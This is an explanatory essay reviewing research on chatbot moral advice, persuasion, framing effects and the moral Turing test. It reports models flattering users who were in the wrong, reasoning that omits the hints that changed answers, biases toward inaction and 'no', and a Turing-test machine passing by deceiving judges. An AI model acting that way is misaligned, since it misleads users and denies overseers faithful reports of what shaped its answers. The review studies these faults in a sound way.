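In their third experiment, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people advice that always favoured the selfish option. One group read the usual reasons, such as what the seller could do with an extra $100. A second read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma that made it as long as the other versions. A third read absurd reasons: laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, and fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

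The recommendation alone moved people 7 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply that the usual reasons moved them about 10 points, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. The absurd reasons backfired, moving people 7 points towards the unselfish option, which the researchers had not predicted.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people mostly defer to the recommendation. They think readers check the advice for obvious faults and go along with it if it "seems good enough". The backfiring fits this account well. The comparison between advice with the usual reasons and advice with none is less decisive, because the figures are compatible with the reasons adding nothing or as much as 7 points, which would double the effect of the recommendation alone.

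Even the bare recommendation included some reasoning. It advised selling the laptop "for more money" and repeated both prices. The extra money is the main argument for selling to the stranger, so a reader could have reconsidered that argument without the adviser's help.

A larger experiment had the same result with a different kind of dilemma. In *Justification optional* (2026), Krügel and colleagues gave 1,269 people advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Participants followed the advice no more readily when it included reasons, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that any advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, the explanation may matter less than having someone else decide.

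Participants in Landes and colleagues' study rated AdviceAI's quality and trustworthiness highest when it gave the usual reasons, lower when it gave none, and lowest when it gave absurd ones. An explanation can therefore improve a model's ratings without clearly making its verdict more persuasive.

### Arguments for opposite sides

A model's success in persuading people of an answer is little reason to believe that answer if the model can also persuade people of the opposite one. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested whether GPT-4o could talk people out of either answer to two moral dilemmas. The 130 participants in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, judged whether to divert a trolley from five people towards one, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. They then read GPT-4o's arguments against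 whichever answer they had given. Afterwards, 32 per cent changed their answer about diverting the trolley and 37 per cent changed their answer about pushing the man.

Of every 100 participants, about 65 had at first approved of diverting the trolley and 35 had not. If a third of each group changed sides, 22 people would turn against diverting it and 12 would come to approve of it, leaving 55 in favour. Thirty-four people would have changed their minds, and if the question has a right answer, either the 22 or the 12 would have moved away from it.

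The true effect of the arguments may be smaller than a third. An experimenter reminded each participant of their first answer and had them read the counterargument aloud, so some may have changed sides out of politeness. The scale had six points and no middle, so moving from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal. Some people would probably have switched without reading a counterargument, and there was no control group that answered twice to measure how many.

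In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as the rule against killing, and the other argued for whatever would produce the best overall outcome. Each of 124 participants answered 20 dilemmas alone and, a week later, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots.

The researchers measured people's attachment to rules and to outcomes separately, so a person can score high on both. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would lead to a better overall outcome. In the other ten, the harm would achieve too little to be worthwhile, so both rules and outcomes count against it. The outcome score is the share of not-worthwhile harms a person rejects minus the share of worthwhile harms they reject. The rule score is the share of worthwhile harms they reject divided by one minus the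 outcome score. Someone who rejects nine of the ten not-worthwhile harms and five of the ten worthwhile ones has an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a rule score of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

Each chatbot argued from either rules or outcomes, strengthening participants' leaning toward that approach and having little effect on their leaning toward the other. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on outcomes. Two weeks later, when participants answered the dilemmas again on their own, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take these remaining differences as a sign of "deep internalization", but participants were answering the same 20 dilemmas for the third time, and some may have remembered their earlier answers.

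A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the chatbots affected views on questions they had not discussed. Participants considered 11 new policies, ranging from legal euthanasia to compulsory organ donation. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, and people more attached to rules were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. This suggests that the chatbot indirectly reduced support for the policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no such indirect effect. However, the analysis relies on a correlation between people's leanings and their votes, which other differences between them could partly explain.

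In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For some acts, a chatbot then tried to push their rating towards the other half of the scale. Ratings of acts that people had first judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts they had first judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later, although only 26 people contributed to this second set of figures. Ratings of acts they discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

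Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them a second time, and the persuasive chatbot always pushed in that direction, so drift alone might explain the change in ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the acts in the neutral condition had started near the middle, so that condition is a poor check for drift. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing. The researchers infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but they do not seem to have asked participants directly.

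Teng and colleagues also suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by people, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's views usually fades within about three days, but their own study had no human persuader for comparison. Tamura and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between people and language models, although it was not limited to moral questions.

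### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask about their own quarrels usually already have an answer they prefer. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with its users or flatters them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average.

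The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the posters and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were, on scales from 1 to 7, when the reply took their side.

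| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to make amends | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, varied label | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People who received the flattering replies were more sure of themselves, less willing to apologise, and thought the replies were better. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. Neither a warmer tone nor a label naming a human or an AI as the author changed the effect of flattery on their judgments.

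In the imagined conflicts, participants gave the higher rating to the reply that was worse by the forum's standard. Reddit users can be wrong, but they clearly agreed on these cases. The live chats are harder to interpret because some participants had probably been in the right, and the critical chatbot gave them bad advice.

Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said that "users are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways" (Stanford University, 2026). Users may know this only in general and find it hard to apply to their own case. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the flattering replies "objective" or "fair", and flattery had a stronger effect on those who found the adviser more objective.

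Because the experiments compared flattery with criticism, they cannot show how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read one as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. A second request to GPT-4o removed any approving language from its answers. In their three-week trial, users of the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not detectably more than users of the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did.

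Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. A good adviser should often prompt such doubt, but people do not necessarily seek it out. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. This group tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

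Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, asked about 1,000 people to judge replies to conflicts, with the replies ranging from critical to gushing. People trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies most and rated them as most competent, while heavy praise lowered both ratings. Cheng and colleagues compared only two kinds of reply, so they could not have seen this decline. It suggests that mild flattery is most likely to influence people unnoticed, since it does not reduce their trust in the adviser.

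Newer models still differ in how much they flatter. Yu and Rau had ten models from 2026 respond to real conflicts and then rate all the responses for sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the highest. The models flattered more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work.

### Did people simply see a good reason?

Changing your mind after hearing advice is often sensible. The laptop's owner may not have considered that the uncle has already turned down another laptop because of the promise. If a chatbot points this out and the owner then keeps the promise, the owner has learned something relevant, whether or not the chatbot understood it.

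Several of the results fit this benign reading. People rejected the advice about sentient laptops, so they don't accept all advice. In Tamura and colleagues' study, those who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to change sides, while general trust in AI made no detectable difference. Even the success of the useless AdviceAI can be read this way, because its final advice was sensible and a bad adviser can still give a good reason. Participants seem to have noticed the improvement, since their quality rating rose from −33 to about 1.

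It can be rational to be persuaded by arguments for either side of a moral dilemma. There are real considerations on each side, and most participants in these experiments heard a case for only one. Similarly, a juror who hears only the prosecution will lean towards conviction, even after listening carefully, but a court would not treat that juror's opinion as proof of guilt. A reader's change of mind after one-sided advice is equally weak evidence that the model's verdict is right.

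The benign reading is harder to reconcile with the effect of recommendations given without reasons. If people had been persuaded mainly by good reasons, removing those reasons should have clearly reduced the effect, but it didn't in either experiment. Deferring to an adviser with a good record can be reasonable, but people who had just been told to try interpretive dance shifted their judgments as much as those who had received useful advice.

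Neither experiment tested plausible but flawed reasons. People can reject the opinion of a fortune-telling squirrel without any moral judgment. They would find it harder to spot the flaw in the safety-net argument that GPT-4 gave the man with the secret trust fund. A reader who changed their mind because of that argument would have been responding to a bad reason.

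## Do a model's stated reasons fit its verdicts?

A model's stated reasons usually fit its verdicts, but the verdicts can also depend on factors missing from those reasons. Models have changed their answers to moral dilemmas when researchers renamed the options, swapped "approve" for "oppose" in the question, or retold the same story from another point of view. People are inconsistent too, though reversing the question affected them much less than it affected the models. Newer models handle some of these changes better and others worse.

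### How to check a justification

Suppose a model tells the laptop's owner to keep the promise to the uncle, because a promise binds even when breaking it would benefit the owner. If this justification expresses moral competence, the verdict should follow from it, as it does here. The verdict should also stay the same when details irrelevant to the promise change, such as when the options are called A and B instead of 1 and 2. And it should change when something relevant does, such as when the uncle calls off the deal.

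Raters in a blind comparison can't check most of this, because they see a single answer to a single version of the question.

Even when a reason fits the verdict, something else may have produced it. A councillor might oppose a new road because it would spoil the view from his house, but argue in public that it would bring more traffic. His argument supports his vote and may be sound, but it isn't a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what produced the decision. If the road were moved out of his sight, his vote would change even though the traffic argument would still apply. Researchers test models similarly, by changing one detail and seeing whether the verdict changes.

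### Kohlberg's stages and "moral ventriloquism"

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development by asking people about dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg cared less about the decision than about the reasons people gave for it. He sorted the reasons into six stages and thought people move through the stages in order as they grow up, and that few reach the last.

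Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, applied his scheme to 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The models answered six dilemmas: the Heinz case, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The researchers posed each dilemma in three ways: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models sorted the more than 600 responses by stage.

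| Stage | Main concern | Models' responses | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Rights and social agreements | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | 5% |

About 86 per cent of the models' responses fell in the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent of people's. The models' averages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00, and the three ways of asking made no significant difference.

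Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". Developers train models partly on ratings of their answers, and the researchers think this rewards talk of rights and universal principles. A model could then learn the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it in people. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and say confirming it would require evidence from inside the models.

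The researchers also compared the models' reasons with their choices. The two mostly went together, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. This "moral decoupling" was most pronounced in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least pronounced in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two large models trained to reason at length.

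### What the stages can and cannot show

A high stage of moral reasoning is poor evidence of ventriloquism, because a competent moral philosopher would score just as high. She would probably appeal to rights or principles in all six dilemmas, and nobody would infer that she was only imitating moral thought. A model's reasoning also isn't suspect just because it didn't develop the way a child's does. Children reach the later stages slowly, if at all, but a model learns from a great deal of adult writing, some of it by philosophers.

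Kasat and colleagues also report that each model's stage hardly varied between dilemmas, although one of their captions describes DeepSeek V3.1 as notably less consistent. They argue that a system producing identical outputs for different problems is not reasoning about those problems. But answers at the same stage can make different arguments. Someone could appeal to rights when discussing both stolen food and a doctor's honesty, for example, without repeating the same argument. The models' choices also differed between dilemmas. They almost always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and almost always followed it in the doctor dilemma.

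A mismatch between reasons and choices would be much stronger evidence, because it would be a fault in anyone's reasoning. If the philosopher argued that promises must be kept whatever the consequences and then advised selling the laptop to the stranger, we would doubt her argument, her advice or both.

The study measures this mismatch indirectly. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts. Yet in one of the study's charts, breaking the rule counts as the principled choice. A doctor who tells a patient the truth follows a rule, but may do so out of respect for the patient's right to know, which is a high-stage reason. If the researchers counted such cases as mismatches, some of the decoupling they found involves no contradiction. Finding out would require reading each response and judging whether the stated reason supports the choice.

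The classification itself is uncertain. The three models that served as judges gave similar average stages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but they may all be swayed by the same vocabulary, and the researchers did not check them against human raters. The human percentages are round estimates, and one of their stated sources, the Moral Machine experiment, recorded whom people would want a self-driving car to spare but not why.

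The paper also gives two ranges for how far the models differ from people, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The models range from 0.20 to 0.76 in one chart, while in another they are all above 0.60, with a mean of 0.71. The higher range fits a further chart in which nearly every response is at Stage 5 or 6, since a model with no responses below Stage 5 would score at least 0.61. But the table puts 14 per cent of responses below Stage 5, which gives a divergence of only about 0.36. The paper may therefore mix two versions of the classification. Most responses are at Stage 5 or 6 in both, but the exact figure of 86 per cent is uncertain.

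Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say, so a high score may reflect only that overlap. As a partial control, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained for programming, which used a sparser moral vocabulary. They write that it scored lower than its general-purpose counterparts, but it averaged 5.33, higher than the 5.00 for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size.

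*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral hypocrisy", in which models' judgments of particular cases did not match the abstract principles they endorsed. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the grounds that people and models select for their moral judgments. In one group of cases, the ground people selected most often was keeping promises, at 26.9 per cent. Models selected it far less often and relied more on harm, respect and justice. A model can therefore agree with people about a case for reasons they would not have given, though this doesn't make its reasons insincere or wrong.

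### Renaming the options

Changing a label adds no moral information, so it should never change a verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested whether it does, using scenarios modelled on the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses who dies. The scenarios vary the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they are people or pets.

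The two researchers first found a flaw in an earlier study of models' preferences. In its scenarios, "Case 1" saved the larger group three times as often as "Case 2". A model that picked "Case 1" every time would therefore have appeared to favor saving more lives.

They rebuilt the scenarios so that neither option had an advantage, then gave four models 16 versions of each one. They replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", swapped the labels, changed the punctuation, or turned the instruction into a question. The table shows how often two of these changes altered the answer, and how often a model gave the same answer all 16 times.

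| Model | Changed to (A) and (B) | Case labels swapped | Same answer all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 10.0% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 38.8% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 36.7% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg did not test GPT-4 on all these variations, but on the rebuilt scenarios it chose "Case 2" 59 per cent of the time and "Case 1" 33 per cent. A model that ignored the labels should have chosen each about equally often.

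Their conclusion that models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas goes too far, because many of the scenarios offer no good reason to choose either side. When only the victims' sex differed, Llama 3.1 70B's answers varied across wordings in 70 per cent of cases on average. But someone who thinks that men's and women's lives matter equally, and has to name one option in a single word, could reasonably choose at random. Inconsistency is a more serious fault where one option is clearly better, as when the choice is between people and pets. There the model's answers varied in 16 per cent of cases, which is much better but still far from reliable.

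These models are small and mostly old, so they are a poor guide to current ones. The researchers also did not test the 16 wordings on people, whose judgments do shift for irrelevant reasons. In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral scenarios affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

### Doing nothing and answering "no"

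Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people and models directly in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, published in PNAS. In their first experiment, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 realistic problems. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set good consequences against a moral rule, as in assisted suicide.

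In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also favoured it in some choices about helping others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a job that someone hates but that helps many people. The models made the altruistic choice 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in the job, but only about half the time when it meant taking action. People made it about half the time in both cases.

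A preference for inaction can be reasonable. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model's preference might reflect that distinction. But the distinction has little bearing on whether to leave a job or stay. If a model justifies staying by the good the work does for others, the same reason should count when helping them requires action.

The study also found a bias that is harder to defend. When the researchers asked about the same choice in opposite ways, such as whether it would be wrong to do something and whether it would be wrong not to do it, most of the models leaned towards "no" both times, so rewording the question could reverse their advice. According to 404 Media, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. The researchers found both biases again in everyday dilemmas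 adapted from Reddit, which they also put to 491 people.

Training on human approval may cause the two biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that a version of Llama 3.1 without chatbot training did not show them, while the chatbot version did. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of models' responses are not enough to detect such problems. Someone who reads one well-argued "no" can't tell that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

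### Newer models and reversed questions

Later models still show this kind of bias, but in different forms. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. One of his measures is how often a model favours a course of action when "yes" would endorse it, minus how often it favours the same course when "no" would. A model scores −1 if it always answers "no" and 0 if the wording doesn't affect its answers.

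Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with extended reasoning off, although Huang could use only part of the planned data for it. Most of that score came from the word "no", and the rest came from the order of the printed options. Turning reasoning on brought the score 0.70 closer to zero.

When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, GPT-5.6-Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving of an act or opposing it. The bias was 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and it fell to 0.22 with more reasoning. An ordinary test that only reverses the question would not have detected this bias, since the model seemed almost unbiased, at −0.08, when it answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning.

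Every version Huang tested had at least one measurable bias, though with so many measurements, some of the smaller biases may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5, at its maximum reasoning level, had only small biases. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how well it did.

Huang's other results are more favourable to the models. When the models rated each course of action on a numerical scale instead of answering yes or no, their positions stayed fairly stable across different scales and wordings. He also let them state a decision in their own words and had two other models record which side each response took. The two agreed on 99.3 per cent of the responses, and the decisions closely matched the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

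So these models often do have a consistent position on a dilemma, and a forced yes or no can hide it. In the blind comparisons, models wrote whole paragraphs, so the studies of single-word answers probably exaggerate how unstable those paragraphs are. Huang points out that a coherent position doesn't prove moral competence, since a model can be consistently wrong.

### Retelling everyday dilemmas

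van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each said who was at fault and explained why. Another model then rewrote the posts without altering the underlying conflict, and the four models judged them again. The researchers also varied the instructions on a smaller set of 100 original posts. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

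| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial detail added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| Point of view changed | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to a separate message | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instruction to judge | 55.0% |

Even across three identical runs, a model's verdict varied on 8.3 per cent of the posts on average. Compared with this baseline, changes to trivial details had no clear effect, but most of the other changes did.

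In one post, a man's girlfriend asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, although caffeine often makes her anxious. He asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it, and she feels judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. In its explanation, Claude described him as "paternalistic" and overstepping boundaries. Those criticisms are reasonable, but they apply equally to the first version, because he behaved the same way in both.

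His new confidence may be relevant to his character, and it might have made human readers like him less too. The changes in point of view may also matter, since a story about "the main person" creates more distance than a confession. The researchers accept that their rewrites may have subtly changed how responsible someone seemed. They did not show the rewritten posts to people, so we can't tell from this study whether models are more easily swayed than human readers.

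Verdicts changed most often in unclear cases. Models that had blamed nobody changed their verdict 54 per cent of the time after a rewrite, compared with 8.9 per cent when they had blamed only the other party. People are also likely to want advice on unclear cases. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes an extreme example. Researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. It said yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent of the time, and avoided or refused the question in the rest.

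The clearest failures come from changing the instructions, because the story stays the same. A language model writes in order, so an explanation that follows a verdict cannot have helped produce that verdict. When the models were asked to explain first, nearly a quarter of the verdicts changed, and the models more often blamed everyone or no one. In these cases at least, the reasons written after a verdict were not the ones the model would have reached by explaining first.

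van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models' explanations are "verdict-conditioned rationalizations". One of their arguments is that the explanations changed their vocabulary and confidence along with the instructions. This is weak support on its own, since an honest explanation should also change when the verdict does. The effect of the order is better evidence.

When the researchers gave models only the story, without asking them to judge it, the share of responses that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. The size of the drop is uncertain because another model had to infer the verdicts from free-form advice, and human annotators doing the same task often disagreed about the exact category. But this version is the closest to how people use chatbots. A model that would blame the narrator if asked for a verdict may offer sympathy and practical tips to someone who only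 describes the quarrel.

Four models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, were only a little steadier, with 19.4 per cent of their verdicts changing overall. They often checked their conclusions in their written reasoning, but their verdicts were less stable on the posts where they did so. The most likely explanation is that hard cases prompt more checking, so this doesn't show that checking makes verdicts less stable.

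A good moral judge must also change the verdict when the facts call for it, and models do respond to changed facts. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas with added details about consequences, emotions or relationships, of kinds known to shift human judgments. Nearly all the models became more willing to break a rule. However, the details that affected models most differed from those that affected people most, and an emotional detail can sway a judge without being a good reason to change the verdict.

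### Do models report what influenced them?

If renaming an option changes a verdict, the model's explanation will almost certainly omit the name and cite the number of lives or the victims' rights instead. Unstable verdicts are therefore indirect evidence that the explanations are not fully faithful.

Researchers have also tested faithfulness directly, mostly on questions with known answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models mentioned hints more often than similar models without training in extended reasoning, but in most cases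 a reader would not have learned why the answer had changed.

Later that year, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a more hopeful conclusion. When it gave models hints they could use only by working through several steps, their written reasoning almost always revealed the hints. Written reasoning may thus be a good guide to how a model reached its answer only when the model needed that reasoning to get there. Many everyday moral questions probably don't require it, since a model can say that robbery is wrong without working through any steps.

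Two problems make it hard to say how much newer models have improved. First, the results depend on how researchers decide whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint, which is the subject of *Measuring faithfulness depends on how you measure* (2026). Second, the reasoning a model writes before it answers can differ from the explanation it then gives. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in open-weight reasoning models. The gap matters for moral advice because many users read only the final explanation, as the raters in the blind studies did.

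People can't reliably report their own reasons either. In a 2012 experiment in Sweden, Lars Hall and colleagues had 160 people mark how far they agreed with moral statements, then used a trick sheet of paper to reverse the meaning of two of them. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked. A person can therefore have ordinary human competence and still give unfaithful explanations, and some philosophers doubt that moral skill requires giving reasons at all.

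Unfaithful reasons can do harm when someone learns from them. A person who asks a chatbot about one quarrel may remember the reason it gave and apply it to the next quarrel. If that reason had little to do with the chatbot's verdict, it may lead the person to a conclusion the chatbot would have rejected.

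## Can answers to questions show that a machine is a moral agent?

Answers can be evidence of moral agency, but philosophers disagree about whether they could ever be enough. A moral agent is someone who can act rightly or wrongly and can fairly be held responsible for it. *When is any agent a moral agent?* uses a definition of this kind and rejects the moral Turing test as a litmus test. A moral agent does not have to be good. A swindler is one, which is why we blame him, but a book of ethics is not, even if its advice is sound. Most of the recent experiments tested how good a machine's answers were, and a high rating would not settle whether the machine is a moral agent.

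### Arnold and Scheutz's case for verification

Arnold and Scheutz had robots and other autonomous systems in mind, not chatbots. In outline, their argument is:

1. A moral Turing test rewards a machine for resembling a moral person, even if the judges consider its actions as well as its words.
2. A machine can achieve that resemblance by deceiving the judges, while reasoning badly, or by behaving worse than it could.
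3. Before relying on an autonomous system, people need to know that it will reason and act well.

A moral Turing test is not enough to show that a machine is a moral agent. Designers should build systems whose reasoning is open to inspection, so that others can verify in advance how the systems will act.

The worry about deception arises partly from the test's format. Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, a survey written in Russian, points out that a judge might ask, "Are you a machine?" This isn't a moral question, but the reply will be honest or dishonest. A machine that tells the truth gives itself away, so one that passes has lied or dodged the question. The organisers could ban the question, but a judge could still ask the moral question of whether it would be wrong for the other player to lie about what it is.

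A defender could answer that bluffing in a game isn't dishonest, because everyone has accepted the rules, as in poker. That seems fair, but it weakens the test in another way. If the machine's statements about itself are only moves in a game, its remarks about cruelty or promises may be too, which would make them weaker evidence of how it would treat anyone outside the game.

The complaint that a machine might have to behave worse than it could applies only to the original test, since a machine can pass the comparative test by behaving better than the person. The other two complaints apply to both tests. A model whose verdict depends on whether the options are labelled A and B can still give a judge one well-argued answer.

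Verification would involve examining the machine's program. Suppose a hospital robot must never give out medicine without a nurse's approval. If its program represents that rule explicitly, engineers can check that the robot follows it in every situation they have specified. A judge who only talked to the robot would learn only that it claimed to follow the rule.

Someone still has to choose which rules to verify. Engineers might verify that the robot always tells patients the truth about a diagnosis, but doctors could disagree about whether it should tell a frightened patient at midnight. Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed their test to avoid this kind of disagreement. Verification doesn't avoid it, although it lets people see which rule they disagree about. Verification is also hard to apply to a language model, because its answers don't come from a readable list of rules. The model's explanations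 are a poor substitute for such a list, since they can leave out what changed its verdict.

### Talking about right and wrong

Arnold and Scheutz object to imitation. Thomas and Hussain object to the kind of performance that the judges see:

1. Calling an act right or wrong is different from doing something right or wrong.
2. A person can be good at judging acts and still not act well.
3. Morality is mainly about what an agent does.
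4. The moral Turing test examines only what a machine says.

Conclusion: the test does not assess whether a machine is moral.

Their example is a writer at a laptop who correctly says that it is good for Mr X to help Mr Y, but who may never help anyone.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it doesn't fit the version in which judges read descriptions of real actions. Thomas and Hussain reply that a description doesn't guarantee that the agent performs the action. But in that version the machine has already acted, so the remaining worry is whether the description is accurate and complete. Thomas and Hussain also write as if the machine evaluated the descriptions, when in this version the judges do. They present Arnold and Scheutz as asking for a test based on actions, but Arnold and Scheutz reject imitation as a standard even when the judges look at actions.

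The line between talk and action is also less clear for an adviser. When the man with the secret trust fund asks whether to tell his spouse, the reply is itself an act that can help or harm him, so people who rate it are judging a small piece of conduct. That conduct is undemanding, because a chatbot gives up nothing by recommending honesty, while the owner of the laptop has to give up $100 to keep the promise to the uncle. Thomas and Hussain's objection is most convincing here, since people often learn how much someone cares about a principle from what that person will sacrifice for it.

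### Bohn's defence

Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test: a defense*, asks whether an AI can act morally and defends the test as a "good sufficiency test" for whether it can. As with Turing's own test, passing is sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that can act morally may still fail. An honest machine, for example, would fail if it admitted to being a machine.

Bohn's view of acting morally, as Antipov reports it, requires enough autonomy to choose an action that counts as moral. Antipov compares the test to pointing: judges can pick out something that acts morally without first agreeing on a theory of ethics. A reconstruction of the case for the test might go as follows:

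1. An AI acts morally if it is autonomous enough to choose moral actions and does choose them.
2. People can recognise such choices from behaviour, without a shared theory of ethics.
3. A machine that passes a searching moral Turing test behaves as someone who makes such choices would.

Conclusion: a machine that passes acts morally.

The second premise gets some support from how we treat other people. We lend a neighbour our house keys because of what she has said and done, without inspecting her brain. The philosopher James Moor, quoted in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020), made a similar argument about thinking. His best explanation of other people's actions included their thinking, so he believed that they think, and he saw no reason why he could not come to know about computers in the same way. Demanding more evidence from a machine than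 from a neighbour can look like prejudice.

However, we have reason to demand more evidence from a machine than from the neighbour. We know that she grew up among people, can be hurt, and has a reputation to lose, which makes it likely that her kind words come from roughly the same source as ours. A language model may instead produce kind words because it learned from an enormous amount of human writing that contains them. That doesn't rule out moral agency, but it makes the same words weaker evidence of it.

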